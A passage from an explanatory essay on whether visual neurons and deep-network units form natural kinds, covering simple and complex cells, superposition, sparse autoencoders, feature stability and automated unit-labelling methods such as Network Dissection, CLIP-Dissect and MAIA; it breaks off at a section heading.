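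Some cells in a detailed simulation switch class in this way when they are measured by voltage instead of spikes. Antolík, Cagnol and colleagues (2024) simulated a patch of cortex five millimetres square in *A comprehensive data-driven model of cat primary visual cortex*. Cagnol, Antolík and colleagues (2025) used a slightly modified version in *Non-linearity of spatial integration varies across layers of primary visual cortex* and classified its cells by their spikes. They then left out of their analysis any simple cell with a voltage ratio below 1, meaning that its mean rise in voltage was larger than its swing at the grating's frequency.

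Real cells may not switch class often, at least when experimenters use a different test. For *Hidden Complexity of Synaptic Receptive Fields in Cat V1* (2014), Fournier, Monier and colleagues recorded from inside 38 neurons. They classified most of the cells by comparing where light and dark squares made them fire, then repeated the comparison with the voltages. Only one cell classed as simple by its spikes became complex by its voltage. This suggests that the threshold widens existing differences in the voltage more than it creates new ones. So one can accept Priebe and colleagues' result and still think that the labels track something in a cell's input.

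### Other measures of the same cells

A defender of the two classes could also reply that the modulation ratio is only a convenient substitute for Hubel and Wiesel's maps of the receptive field. Perhaps two groups would appear if physiologists directly measured how much the regions excited by light overlap with those excited by dark.

Mata and Ringach tried this with 300 cells in the visual cortex of anaesthetized macaques. They flashed small bright and dark dots at random positions and related each spike to the dots that came shortly before it. This gave each cell one map of where bright dots raised or lowered its firing and another for dark dots. The two maps are opposites in an ideal simple cell, because darkness inhibits the cell wherever light excites it, and the same in an ideal complex cell.

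Mata and Ringach compared each pair of maps in five ways, four of them taken from earlier work. The correlation between the maps had two clear peaks, as did an older index of how much they differ. Measures of overlap and relative phase showed a weaker tendency towards two peaks. The fifth measure, the distance between the centres of the regions excited by light and by darkness, divided by the regions' typical size, had only one peak. They considered this distance arguably the most direct version of the classic definition, so two real classes should have produced two peaks in it.

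Mata and Ringach traced the disagreement to another nonlinear measure. A correlation compares the shapes of two maps but not their strengths. Suppose that a cell's map for dark dots is h and its map for bright dots is εh, where ε is a small number. The correlation is +1 if ε is 0.01, which makes the cell look perfectly complex, and −1 if ε is −0.01, which makes it look perfectly simple. Yet the two cells barely differ, since both respond almost entirely to dark dots. Mata and Ringach found similar pairs among their recordings. In one pair, both cells responded strongly to dark dots and weakly to bright ones, but their correlations were −0.56 and 0.18, which would put them in different classes.

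To avoid this problem they devised a measure that takes strength into account:

relative amplitude = (strength of the weaker map ÷ strength of the stronger map) × cos θ.

θ is the angle between the two maps when each is treated as a list of numbers, so cos θ is their correlation. The measure runs from −1 for an ideal simple cell to +1 for an ideal complex cell, and the two cells with ε = ±0.01 get almost the same score. The distribution of scores across the macaque cells had one broad peak, with a mean of 0.15.

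Finally, Mata and Ringach simulated 250 receptive fields. Each combined a region that light excites and darkness inhibits with a region that has the opposite preference. They drew the distance between the regions from the single-peaked distribution they had measured, and varied the strengths of the regions at random. The simulated cells reproduced the main results: four measures had two peaks, while distance and relative amplitude each had one. Cells that share a single design can therefore appear to form two classes. The researchers admitted that their model was too simple and that it described the receptive fields without showing how the cortex produces them.

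Their data also have limits. They could not calculate the distance for cells with only one excited region, so the most direct test left these cells out. They measured the modulation ratio in only 98 cells, and its two peaks did not reach statistical significance. They attributed this to the gratings, which they had not fully adjusted to each cell. Because they recorded spikes, the threshold could have made excitation look stronger relative to inhibition than it was, which would especially affect relative amplitude.

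### What a single peak leaves open

Mechler and Ringach's argument shows that two peaks do not establish two kinds of cell, but it gives no reason to infer a single kind from a single peak. In many countries, for example, adult heights form one broad peak even though men are taller than women on average. When two groups of equal size have bell-shaped scores with the same spread, the combined curve has one peak unless their averages are more than two standard deviations apart. Two kinds of cell with different wiring could overlap in the same way and produce a single peak in Priebe and colleagues' voltage ratios.

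A measure can also hide a gap between two real kinds of cell. Suppose the maps for light and dark have exactly opposite patterns in half the population and the same pattern in the other half, and the strength of the weaker map varies evenly from zero to the full strength of the stronger one. Relative amplitude is then spread evenly from −1 to 1 with no gap, although the correlation separates the two kinds perfectly. Mata and Ringach could reply that when one map is nearly blank, its sign hardly matters. That is a fair answer if the sign is an accident of small inputs. If two different circuits produce the two signs, the correlation is the better measure, and we cannot tell from the distribution of scores which of these is true.

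Boyd's standard requires a common cause, not a gap between classes, so someone defending complex cells as a kind needs to find that cause in what the cells receive or how they connect. Physiologists and modellers have looked for it in the strength of feedback between cells, the mixture of inputs to each cell, and the layers of the cortex.

### Gain instead of separate circuits

In 1999, before the dispute over thresholds began, Chance, Nelson and Abbott proposed a cause for the difference between simple and complex cells. In their model, both get similar input from outside the cortex, but complex cells receive more excitation from their neighbours. Strong excitation of this kind makes a simple cell behave like a complex one.

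A stripped-down version shows why. Take a group of cells that share an orientation but prefer different phases, spread evenly round the cycle. Each cell receives the input of a simple cell, which is cos φ when that is positive and zero otherwise, with φ measured from the cell's own preferred phase. This input has a mean of 1/π, and its F1 is 1/2. Each cell also receives g times the average response of the group, where g is a number between 0 and 1. Whatever the grating's phase, some cells prefer it and others do not, so the group's average response R stays constant. It must satisfy

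R = 1/π + gR,  which gives  R = 1/[π(1 − g)].

The neighbours therefore add a constant amount to each cell's response. This raises the mean, F0, to R and leaves F1 at 1/2, so

F1/F0 = (π/2)(1 − g).

With no feedback the ratio is 1.57, as for an ordinary simple cell. It falls to 1 when g is about 0.36 and to 0.16 when g is 0.9. Feedback multiplies the group's average response by 1/(1 − g), which is called the gain. Every cell in this group follows the same wiring plan, and raising the gain would turn simple cells into complex ones without adding any new type of connection.

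Abbott and Chance took a different view from Mechler and Ringach's in 2002, and Mata and Ringach cite it as such while also listing it among several models in which simple and complex cells are the two ends of a spectrum. The two sides thus agree that cells can vary continuously but explain the variation differently. In the gain model, the fall in the modulation ratio occurs in the cell's input and would remain without the threshold. Strong feedback is also a plausible common cause in Boyd's sense, since it would make a cell tolerant of phase under other tests too. But if g varies smoothly across cells, any line between simple and complex cells will be arbitrary. A large 2004 simulation by Tao and colleagues produced two peaks in the distribution of the modulation ratio without specific wiring for each class.

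### The inputs to each cell

If the two classes had separate circuits, they should receive recognizably different inputs. Fournier and colleagues looked for this difference in their 38 cat neurons, 27 of them complex and 11 simple. They showed each cell a rapidly changing grid of random black, grey and white squares while they recorded its membrane potential. They then looked for the combination of filters that best explained the voltage. If we leave out the slow electrical smoothing by the membrane, for which they made an allowance, their description of a cell has the form

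voltage = constant + L + Σ λₖ qₖ²,

where L is the output of one ordinary filter and each qₖ is the output of a further filter. Swapping light and dark reverses the sign of L but leaves every qₖ² unchanged. L is therefore the simple-like part of the input and the squared terms are the complex-like part. The weights λₖ may be positive, for excitation, or negative, for inhibition. The energy model is the special case with no L and two equal squared terms.

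The recordings did not fit textbook accounts, which predict one squared term for a simple cell, from a filter with the same preferences as L, and two for a complex cell. Thirteen of the 27 complex cells had three or more excitatory squared terms. Seven of the 11 simple cells had at least two, often with orientations or stripe widths quite different from those of L. Inhibitory squared terms appeared in 15 of the complex cells and seven of the simple ones. The total number of squared terms had no detectable relation to how simple a cell was.

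However, the simpler a cell's receptive field, the less its squared terms contributed compared with L, with a correlation of −0.56 for excitatory terms and −0.6 for inhibitory ones. Fournier and colleagues concluded that simple and complex cells receive equally varied complex-like inputs but differ in the balance between these and the simple-like input. This fits Mechler and Ringach's view that cells receive different mixtures of inputs, and it counts against the idea that each class has its own set of inputs.

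Correlations of this size do not rule out two groups, because they would also arise if one group of cells had a high balance, another had a low one, and each varied a good deal. The sample included only 11 simple cells. The researchers point out that the filters are a mathematical summary of everything that reaches the cell, so a filter need not correspond to any particular input neuron. They measured how simple a cell was by the correlation between its maps for light and dark, one of the measures that Mata and Ringach had criticized for exaggerating small differences.

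### Wiring and cortical layers

Antolík and colleagues tied the two labels to different wiring in a simulated cortex. In layer 4, which receives visual signals from the thalamus, excitatory connections tend to link cells with similar receptive fields, and inhibitory connections tend to link cells with opposite ones. In layer 2/3, connections depend on orientation and ignore phase. When a grating drifted past, the voltage of the excitatory cells in layer 4 rose and fell with the bars, as in simple cells, while in layer 2/3 the voltage rose and stayed up, as in complex cells. The simulation also matched many other measurements from cats, such as how sharply cells are tuned to orientation. A difference in wiring could therefore explain the two labels, but the modellers chose the wiring themselves, so the simulation cannot show that a cat's cortex has it.

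A single pooling rule can also produce units with both labels. Boutin, Franciosini and colleagues (2022), in *Pooling strategies in V1 can account for the functional and structural diversity*, trained a two-layer convolutional model of the visual cortex and tried several ways of pooling between the layers. All the first-layer units were simple. When the researchers pooled only across neighbouring positions, the second layer had about as many simple units as complex ones. When they pooled only across neighbouring filters at the same position, it had no complex units. Combining both kinds of pooling, with the filters arranged in a ring, gave a sharp peak of ratios near zero. The type of pooling therefore affected the ratios, but pooling across positions alone applied the same rule to every second-layer unit and still gave ratios on both sides of 1. The difference between those units must have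 come from their learned weights.

Measurements from different layers of real cortex suggest that "complex" may cover two groups. Cagnol and colleagues recorded from inside 33 complex and 16 simple cells in cats. They classified the cells by modulation ratio and by maps of responses to light and dark, and the two methods agreed. To study how each cell combines signals from different parts of the visual field, they showed gratings inside discs of increasing size and inside rings that covered the area each disc left out. If a cell only adds up its input, its response to the largest disc should equal the sum of its responses to a smaller disc and the matching ring.

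Simple cells and the complex cells in deep layers came fairly close to this. In simple cells, the response to the largest disc was smaller than the predicted sum by an average of 23 per cent of that response. The shortfall was 14 per cent in deep complex cells and 53 per cent in the complex cells of the upper layers. The researchers also found the disc that gave each cell its largest response, then showed only the ring that began at the disc's edge. In upper complex cells, the ring raised the voltage by about half as much as the best disc did. It had almost no effect in deep complex cells and simple cells.

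The ring's effect on voltage had two peaks across the complex cells, one for each depth. Its effect on firing rate had only one, because the ring often failed to bring the upper cells to their threshold. Mechler and Ringach described the reverse case, in which the threshold gave a smooth population two peaks. Researchers who record only spikes can therefore miss a difference between two groups or infer one that isn't there.

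Two peaks are no better evidence here than they were in 1991, but Cagnol and colleagues also grouped the cells by depth, which does not depend on the responses to rings, and the two groupings nearly matched. Only one of the 13 deep complex cells responded strongly to the ring, and it was probably an inhibitory neuron. However, the sample is small, and the cells came from two separate bands of depth, so the researchers may have missed intermediate cells between them. Their simulations suggest that the cause may be the long-range connections within each layer, which may reach excitatory and inhibitory neurons in different proportions. Sorting the cells by how they add up signals across space would have put the deep complex cells with the simple cells.

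## The view that single units are the wrong thing to classify

Other researchers think that defenders of feature families and their critics are both wrong to classify single units or single cells. In their view, a network represents properties through patterns of activity across many units, and a single unit usually takes part in several patterns. The usual sign of this is a polysemantic unit, which responds strongly to several unrelated things.

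*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists three reasons why researchers stopped looking for one concept per unit: units are polysemantic, they look like an arbitrary choice of coordinates for describing a layer's activity, and one concept per unit would limit a network to as many concepts as it has units.

### Three features in two units

A layer can store more features than it has units if few of the features are present at once. Researchers call this superposition. Suppose a layer of two units has to record whether a patch of an image contains a whisker, a wheel or a window. A whisker adds 1 to unit 1's activation, a wheel adds 1 to unit 2's, and a window adds 1 to both.

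| The patch contains | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A whisker | 1 | 0 |
| A wheel | 0 | 1 |
| A window | 1 | 1 |
| A whisker and a wheel | 1 | 1 |
| A whisker and a window | 2 | 1 |
| A wheel and a window | 1 | 2 |
| All three | 2 | 2 |

Only two rows are the same. A window alone and a whisker with a wheel both give (1, 1). If each thing appears in 1 per cent of patches, independently of the others, a window alone is 99 times as common as a whisker with a wheel and no window, so a later layer that treats (1, 1) as a window will be right 99 per cent of the time. If each thing appeared in half of all patches, the later layer would be right only half the time, which is why superposition suits rare features.

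Units in the next layer can separate the three features. If a₁ and a₂ are the two activations, ReLU(a₁ − a₂) detects whiskers, ReLU(a₂ − a₁) detects wheels and ReLU(a₁ + a₂ − 1) detects windows. When only one feature is present, its detector outputs 1 and the other two output 0.

If an experimenter sorted the two original units by their responses, unit 1 would look like a whisker detector in photographs of animals and a window detector in photographs of buildings. In the buildings, both units would seem to belong to a family of window detectors. These labels describe the responses correctly, but they classify units that each respond to a mixture of features. The features themselves are directions, meaning patterns of activity across the layer: (1, 0) for whiskers, (0, 1) for wheels and (1, 1) for windows. Although the whisker direction involves only unit 1, that unit is not a whisker detector,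 because windows activate it too.

With only two units, the window direction is just 45 degrees from each of the others. The number of directions that are nearly at right angles to each other grows exponentially with the number of units, and features in such directions interfere only slightly. Fel and colleagues credit this account of superposition to Elhage and colleagues (2022).

### How a sparse autoencoder looks for features

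Researchers don't know the feature directions of a real network in advance. To look for them, they often train a sparse autoencoder. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give the standard form. Let h be the list of a layer's activations. An encoder turns h into a longer list z, and a decoder uses z to rebuild h:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

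The function σ, often a ReLU, keeps the numbers in z from being negative. Each column of W_dec is one feature direction, and the matching number in z says how strongly that feature is present. Researchers call the full set of directions a dictionary. Training adjusts the weights W and biases b to reduce

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α Σ zᵢ.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which discourages using many features at once. The researcher chooses its strength α. The columns of W_dec have a fixed length, because otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by shrinking z and enlarging the columns. The popular TopK version has no penalty. It keeps the k largest numbers in z and sets the rest to zero.

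The penalty matters because many dictionaries can rebuild the same activity. In the example, the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are enough to rebuild every row of the table, but a window then needs both, at a penalty of 2α. If the dictionary also has a direction of length 1 along (1, 1), a window needs only that direction, at a strength of √2, and the penalty falls to 1.41α. Training therefore tends to add a direction for windows.

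Once the autoencoder is trained, researchers still have to work out what each feature means. They usually look at the images that activate the feature most, much as they would for a unit, so a feature's name can be wrong for the same reasons as a unit's.

### The missing curve detectors

Gorton found the extra curve detectors in InceptionV1 by training sparse autoencoders on the network's early layers. Nobody had noticed them by examining single units. The autoencoders also split some polysemantic units into features that were easier to describe. This is good evidence that some units that had looked jumbled contain several clear features, though not that every such unit does.

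*Uncovering Branch-specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) extends this work to the later layers. It reports examples of specialization in every layer from mixed4a to mixed4e, in the branch with 5 × 5 filters and one of the branches with 1 × 1 filters. A feature may therefore have a recognizable place in the network even if it has no unit of its own.

Gorton's result is some evidence that the curve family is a real kind. If "curve detector" were only a convenient name for ten units that looked alike, there would have been no reason to expect more detectors in the gaps between them. The common cause suggested earlier, that curves occur in photographs at every angle, also applies to features spread across several units. But the ten units were not the whole family, and any unit that contributes to one of the extra features partly belongs to the family, whatever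 else it responds to. "Curve detector" is therefore a better name for a kind of feature than for a kind of unit.

Orientation is continuous, so an autoencoder with a larger dictionary can always place another feature between two existing ones. This makes finding detectors in the gaps less impressive. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways an autoencoder can represent a manifold, a smooth and often curved shape that activity traces out as some property of the image varies. It can find a small group of directions that together contain the whole shape, or it can tile the shape with many features that each cover a short stretch. Gorton's curve features could be such tiles, in which case their number depends on the dictionary as well as on InceptionV1.

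### Continuous axes instead of families

If the features in a family vary continuously, describing the variation may be better than listing the members. In neuroscience, a tuning dimension is a property of the stimulus that accounts for much of the variation in a group of neurons' responses. *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* describes an attempt by Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) to find such dimensions automatically. They ran a million photographs through InceptionV1 and recorded the activations of all the channels at one random position in each. They then used standard statistical methods to reduce these activations to a few axes, and generated images for points along each axis to see what changed.

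The researchers first tested the method on 28 artificial Gabor filters that varied in stripe width, angle and phase. Independent component analysis, which looks for axes that vary independently, found all three properties. Principal component analysis, which requires perpendicular axes, missed the angle, and two other methods found none of the properties. In the first two layers of InceptionV1, independent component analysis with 16 axes found every dimension they expected, including phase and several colour contrasts.

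On this description, a simple unit is a point with a stripe width, an angle and a phase, rather than a member of a class. However, the researchers judged by eye what changed along each axis, and they acknowledged the risk of confirmation bias. They also took their expectations from the families that Olah and colleagues had already named, so the axes are not independent evidence for those families. A straight axis is also a poor fit for orientation, because an orientation that keeps turning returns to where it started.

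In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) replaced single directions with blocks of several directions. Their block-sparse featurizer resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it limits the number of active blocks instead of the number of active directions. Activity can take any position within an active block, so one block can hold a whole circle of orientations. Fel and colleagues applied the method to InceptionV1 and concluded that the curve detectors all read from one continuous curve manifold.

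To see what this means, let θ be the angle of a curve in the image and θ₀ the angle that a unit prefers. If the unit's response depends only on the distance between the two, it has the form

r(θ) = c₀ + c₁ cos(θ − θ₀) + c₂ cos 2(θ − θ₀) + …

Since cos(θ − θ₀) = cos θ₀ cos θ + sin θ₀ sin θ, and the later terms expand the same way, every unit in the family is a weighted sum of the same few quantities: cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ and so on. The preferred angle only sets the weights, so a detector for an angle between two others needs no new information.

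The terms with θ are the first harmonic, those with 2θ are the second, and so on. Fel, Kowal and Byun, in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, found several harmonics within the curve block. They suggest that some units respond similarly to curves half a turn apart because these units read the second harmonic, which repeats every half turn.

These findings are compatible with the ten units being real detectors. Even if a layer contained only ten separate detectors with overlapping ranges, its activity would trace a closed loop as a curve rotated, and any smooth response that repeats every 360 degrees is a sum of harmonics. Both descriptions therefore fit the same activity. The manifold description better explains why the detectors blend into one another and why new ones can appear in the gaps. It also partly preserves the curve family, because curves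 still have their own block, separate from the blocks for other features, but it removes any sharp boundary between one member of the family and the next.

Such blocks may be common. Fel, Kowal and Byun report that most of 32,000 concepts in DINOv3, a recent network trained on unlabelled images, have about two to four dimensions. In a test on artificial data with known manifolds, Fel and colleagues found that single blocks recovered between 93 and 97 per cent of the variance of each manifold's contribution, compared with about 53 per cent for a TopK autoencoder. But they built the data to fit their method's assumptions, so the test shows what the method can recover if those assumptions hold in a real network.

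### How far the features depend on the autoencoder

Units have one clear advantage over these features: the network's design fixes them, so an experimenter who repeats an analysis finds the same units. An autoencoder's features also depend on the autoencoder, particularly its dictionary size and the random seed that sets its initial weights. If different autoencoders give different features, the features may be no more intrinsic than the units they were meant to replace.

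The two-unit example shows how the size of the dictionary can matter. Suppose whiskers often appear with windows because many of the photographs show cats on windowsills. The activity is then (2, 1). Rebuilding this activity from the three true directions incurs a penalty of (1 + 1.41)α = 2.41α. A fourth direction along (2, 1) would rebuild it alone, at a penalty of √5 α, or 2.24α. With a larger dictionary, training could therefore add a "cat on a windowsill" detector, although the layer stores only three features. Leask and colleagues reported in 2025 that features vary with the size of the dictionary, and concluded that they are not the basic units of analysis that researchers had hoped for.

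Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, measured the effect of the seed in vision networks. They trained each type of dictionary four times on the same activations from DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, and changed only the seed. They then paired the features from two runs as well as possible and averaged the similarity of the pairs:

stability = max over pairings of (1/n) Σ cos θᵢ,

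where θᵢ is the angle between the two directions in pair i and n is the number of pairs. Identical dictionaries score 1.

| Method | Stability | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| TopK autoencoder | 0.54 | 89.5% |
| Autoencoder with a sparsity penalty | 0.71 | 83.9% |
| Convex matrix factorization | 0.93 | 55.5% |
| Relaxed archetypal autoencoder | 0.93 | 89.3% |

Fel and colleagues interpret a score near 0.5 as roughly equivalent to half of the features staying the same and half being new. But the score is an average, so it could also be near 0.5 if every feature changed somewhat. Either way, a researcher who named the TopK features in one run could not rely on finding them in the next.

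Their remedy, the archetypal autoencoder, requires every feature direction to be a weighted average of activity that real images produce. A relaxed version allows small departures from this. The researchers condensed the activity into 32,000 typical examples to make the calculation manageable. The constraint makes the features much more stable with almost no loss of accuracy (see table).

Stability alone would prove little, because a method that always returned the same arbitrary directions would score 1. Fel and colleagues ran two further tests. One compared the features with the weights that a network uses to recognize each class of object. With 32,000 features, the average similarity between a class's weights and the closest feature rose from 0.31 to 0.62 in the network ResNet50, and from 0.29 to 0.50 in a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and combines information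 across them. This result supports the features because the class weights come from the network, not the autoencoder.

The other test used collages of four objects drawn from a known set, and checked whether a single feature could show whether a given object was present. In DINOv2, accuracy was 81 per cent for the standard TopK autoencoder and 94 per cent for the relaxed archetypal one. The TopK result is poor, because the sets contained between 9 and 20 objects, and always answering "absent" would therefore be right 56 to 80 per cent of the time.

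Features also change when an autoencoder is trained on several networks at once. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) trained a single dictionary of 6,144 features on DINOv2, a vision transformer trained to classify ImageNet, and SigLIP, which was trained to match images with text. Each network had its own encoder and decoder, but all three shared the list z. The autoencoder was trained to rebuild the activity of all three networks from the z computed from any one of them. More than a thousand features were active about equally often in the three networks. But when the researchers compared the shared dictionary with ones trained on each network alone, only 23 per cent of the features had a match for SigLIP, 26 per cent for DINOv2 and 38 per cent for the vision transformer, even though a cosine of 0.5 was enough to count as a match.

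Thasarathan and colleagues conclude that joint training uncovers shared concepts that separate training may miss. The training goal may also partly determine which features appear, since the loss favours any feature that helps to rebuild all three networks. The features most often active in all the networks at once were also the most likely to have matches in the separately trained dictionaries, so they seem to depend least on the training goal.

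The most detailed study of seeds concerns language models. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and counted a feature as reappearing in another run if one of that run's directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it. About 52 per cent of features reappeared in nearly every run and about 10 per cent in almost none. Removing unstable features damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable ones. When they repeated the analysis on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, so stable features reflect something GPT-2 learned.

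The unstable features rarely reappeared individually, but as a group they covered much the same subspace (a set of directions and all their combinations) in every run, so they were not just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which 80 features had directions of their own and 20 shared a plane. The autoencoders found the 80 nearly every time. Within the plane, the directions they found differed from run to run, and a given feature reappeared only about a quarter of the time. If the same thing happens in vision networks, runs might differ in which orientations have curve detectors but share the subspace that contains all the curves.

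This suggests that blocks should be more stable across seeds than directions, and a test on artificial data partly supports this. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, mixed 64 straight features with 64 curved ones and trained block-sparse featurizers with ten different seeds. The results were fairly consistent, and in at least one run each feature had a single block to itself. But some features split between two blocks in one run and not in another, and neither a larger nor a smaller dictionary prevented this. In two real vision networks, DINOv3 and CLIP, most features split among several blocks.

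### Why the nonlinearity gives units a special standing

The best argument for classifying units after all concerns the coordinates that describe a layer's activity. Suppose first that a layer has no nonlinearity. It passes its activity h to the next layer, which multiplies it by a grid of weights V. For any rotation Q,

V h = (V Q⁻¹)(Q h).

An engineer could therefore replace the units with rotated mixtures of them, adjust the next layer's weights to match, and get exactly the same output. In such a network, the objection that units are an arbitrary choice of coordinates would be correct.

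A ReLU changes this because it acts on each unit separately. Take two units with pre-activations (1, −1). ReLU turns them into (1, 0). If we first rotate the pair by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). The rotation has therefore changed what the layer computes. The only invertible changes of coordinates that pass through a ReLU without altering the result are those that reorder the units or multiply each one by a positive number. The units are therefore special coordinates because of how the network computes, regardless of any measured responses.

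The complex Gabor units depend on this. Their input comes from pairs of opposite filters with pre-activations g and −g, whose activations sum to |g|. If we rotate the pair (g, −g) by 45 degrees as before, we get (1.41g, 0). The ReLU turns this into (1.41 ReLU(g), 0), which is zero whenever g is negative, so no later weights can recover |g|. An explanation of the complex Gabors therefore has to mention the individual units, not just the subspace they span.

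A nonlinearity explains why units matter to the computation, but it doesn't show that each unit stands for one thing, and it leaves open whether units fall into kinds. In the example with whiskers, wheels and windows, both units had activations that a ReLU could produce, and both were polysemantic. The ReLUs in the next layer made this mixing workable by removing the negative values that the wrong features would otherwise have produced.

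This view also applies to some places in a network and not to others. Fel and colleagues used an archetypal autoencoder to extract 32,000 features from DINOv2 and measured how concentrated each one is, on a scale from 0 for a direction spread evenly over all units to 1 for a single unit. The features scored far below 1 and only slightly above random directions, which average about 0.2. But these features come from DINOv2's final output for each patch, which sums contributions from earlier layers and has no ReLU or similar function applied to each number, so there is little reason to expect them to line up with units. InceptionV1 applies a ReLU to each curve detector separately, so the DINOv2 result is weak evidence against classifying those detectors.

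A ReLU in an autoencoder's encoder acts on each feature separately, just as a ReLU in a network acts on each unit separately, so the autoencoder gives its features a special status that they may not have in the network under study. Fel and colleagues left the ReLU out of their block-sparse featurizers partly for this reason. They select a block by its overall length, which rotations within the block don't change, so they treat the subspace as real and the directions inside it as a choice of coordinates.

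## Whether a unit keeps its label under a different measure

If the name of a unit or feature direction describes more than the result of one test, other reasonable measures should lead to the same name. An automatic method named one unit in InceptionV1's layer mixed3b "cat", while Olah and colleagues named it "whiskers pointing left". Both names fit a photograph of a cat with visible whiskers, but they imply different responses to a cat with hidden whiskers or to the mirror image of a cat in profile.

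### Matching units with labelled regions

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) pioneered the automatic naming of units. It introduced Broden, a collection of images with labels for about 1,200 concepts, including objects, parts, materials, textures, scenes and colours. Most of the labels apply to individual pixels, so a computer can look up which pixels in a picture show a lamp.

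The method treats each channel as one unit. The experimenter runs all the images through the network and finds the threshold that only 0.5 per cent of the unit's activations exceed, counting every position in every image. The next step is to enlarge each map of activations to the size of its image and mark the pixels above the threshold. If M(x) is the marked region in image x and L(x) is the region labelled with some concept, the score for that concept is the intersection over union:

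IoU = Σ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|.

The vertical bars count pixels, and the sums run over all images that have labels in the same category as the concept, such as objects or colours. A unit counts as a detector for a concept if the score exceeds 0.04. If several concepts qualify, the unit takes the name of the highest-scoring one.

A perfect match scores 1, so 0.04 is a low cut-off. If a concept covers as many pixels as a unit's marked regions do, the unit passes when about 8 per cent of its marked pixels fall on the concept. That is about 15 times as many as chance would produce, because such a concept fills only 0.5 per cent of all pixels. A unit that passes therefore favours the concept, but it may also respond to many other things and miss most examples of the concept. Bau and colleagues found that other cut-offs changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks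 they compared.

Bau and colleagues also asked people to check the names, using an AlexNet trained to recognize scenes. Each person saw the 15 image regions that activated a unit most and decided whether a phrase described most of them. Among units that people could interpret, raters accepted the automatic name for 71 per cent in the last convolutional layer but only 37 per cent in the first. They accepted names written by other people for 91 per cent in the last layer and 82 per cent in the first. Broden has few words for the simple patterns that early layers detect. It also could not have supplied the name "whiskers pointing left", because Bau and colleagues merged labels that differed only in words such as "left" and "top".

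Bau and colleagues also tested whether single units should be named at all. They replaced the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer with randomly rotated mixtures of them. The rotation lost no information, since a later layer could undo it, but the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80 per cent. Single units therefore match named concepts much better than random directions do, which fits with the ReLU being applied to each unit separately. The experiment does not show that units match concepts better than the directions a sparse autoencoder finds, because those directions are not random.

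### Words, descriptions and experiments

Labelling pixels takes a lot of work, and Network Dissection can only choose names from its list. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) avoids the pixel labels by using CLIP, which consists of one network for images and another for text. Each network turns its input into a list of numbers, and CLIP's training makes the two lists similar when the text describes the image.

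Their method has three steps. The first is to compute P(i, m), the match between image i and word m, for every image in a large collection and every word in a vocabulary, such as the 20,000 most common English words. The second is to record the unit's average activation on each image. The third is to find the word whose matches across the images best fit the unit's activations. In its simplest form, their preferred measure of fit takes the set B of images that activate the unit most and gives word t the score

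log p(t | B) − λ log p(t).

Here p(t | B) is high if the word t suits all the images in B, and p(t) is high if it suits images in general. Subtracting the second term, weighted by a λ that the researcher chooses, lowers the scores of words such as "photograph" that fit almost any image. In the final version, an image can belong partly to B.

Researchers can check the results on output units, because each unit's correct name is its class. In a network trained to recognize scenes, CLIP-Dissect gave exactly the right name to 58 per cent of the output units whose classes appear in Broden, compared with 44 per cent for Network Dissection. Oikarinen and Weng also examined 500 randomly chosen units and found the description a good match for 65.5 per cent of them.

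Names from CLIP-Dissect depend on the vocabulary and on the measure of fit. For the output units of another network, the average similarity between the chosen name and the correct one was 0.99 when the vocabulary was the class names, but 0.79 with the 20,000 common words. Using cosine similarity as the measure of fit gave poor names, which Oikarinen and Weng attribute to the weight it places on images that barely activate the unit. A researcher who changes only the measure can therefore get a different name for the same unit.

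A single word cannot express much, so Evan Hernandez and colleagues developed MILAN, which writes a phrase. They introduced it in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022). Their training data came from people who looked at the 15 images that activated a unit most, with everything masked except the regions where the unit was active. *DeViL* (2023), which describes a later method, puts the number of human descriptions at more than 50,000. MILAN learns from these to describe the images for a new unit. *MAMI* (2024) gives its rule, which is to choose the description d that maximizes

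log p(d | E) − log p(d),

where E is the set of masked images. Suppose "animal" has a probability of 0.2 given the images and 0.1 in general, while "whiskers" has 0.05 and 0.001. "Animal" is likelier in both cases, but the images make "whiskers" 50 times more likely and "animal" only twice as likely, so MILAN would choose "whiskers".

These methods name a unit from its responses to existing images. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduced MAIA, which can also run experiments. *AnyBottle* (October 2026) still uses a version of it to name units and autoencoder features. In MAIA, a language model that accepts images studies a unit with a set of tools, using the results of one experiment to plan the next. The model can retrieve the photographs that activate the unit most, generate new images from text, edit images, and measure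 the unit's response to any of them. After 25 rounds it has to give a description. To choose between "cat" and "whiskers pointing left", it could remove the whiskers from a photograph or flip the photograph. But an editing program may change more than the whiskers, and the model can only test explanations that it thinks of.

*A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (2025) lists Describe-and-Dissect after Network Dissection and MILAN. In Describe-and-Dissect, one model describes the images that activate a unit most, and another combines the descriptions. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) adapts MAIA's tools so that the model can write experiments with fewer constraints and reuse their results. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) adds images that resemble the most activating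 ones but barely activate the unit, and reports more accurate and specific labels. For the whisker unit, cats with whiskers pointing right would be useful contrasting images.

### How one unit can get three verdicts

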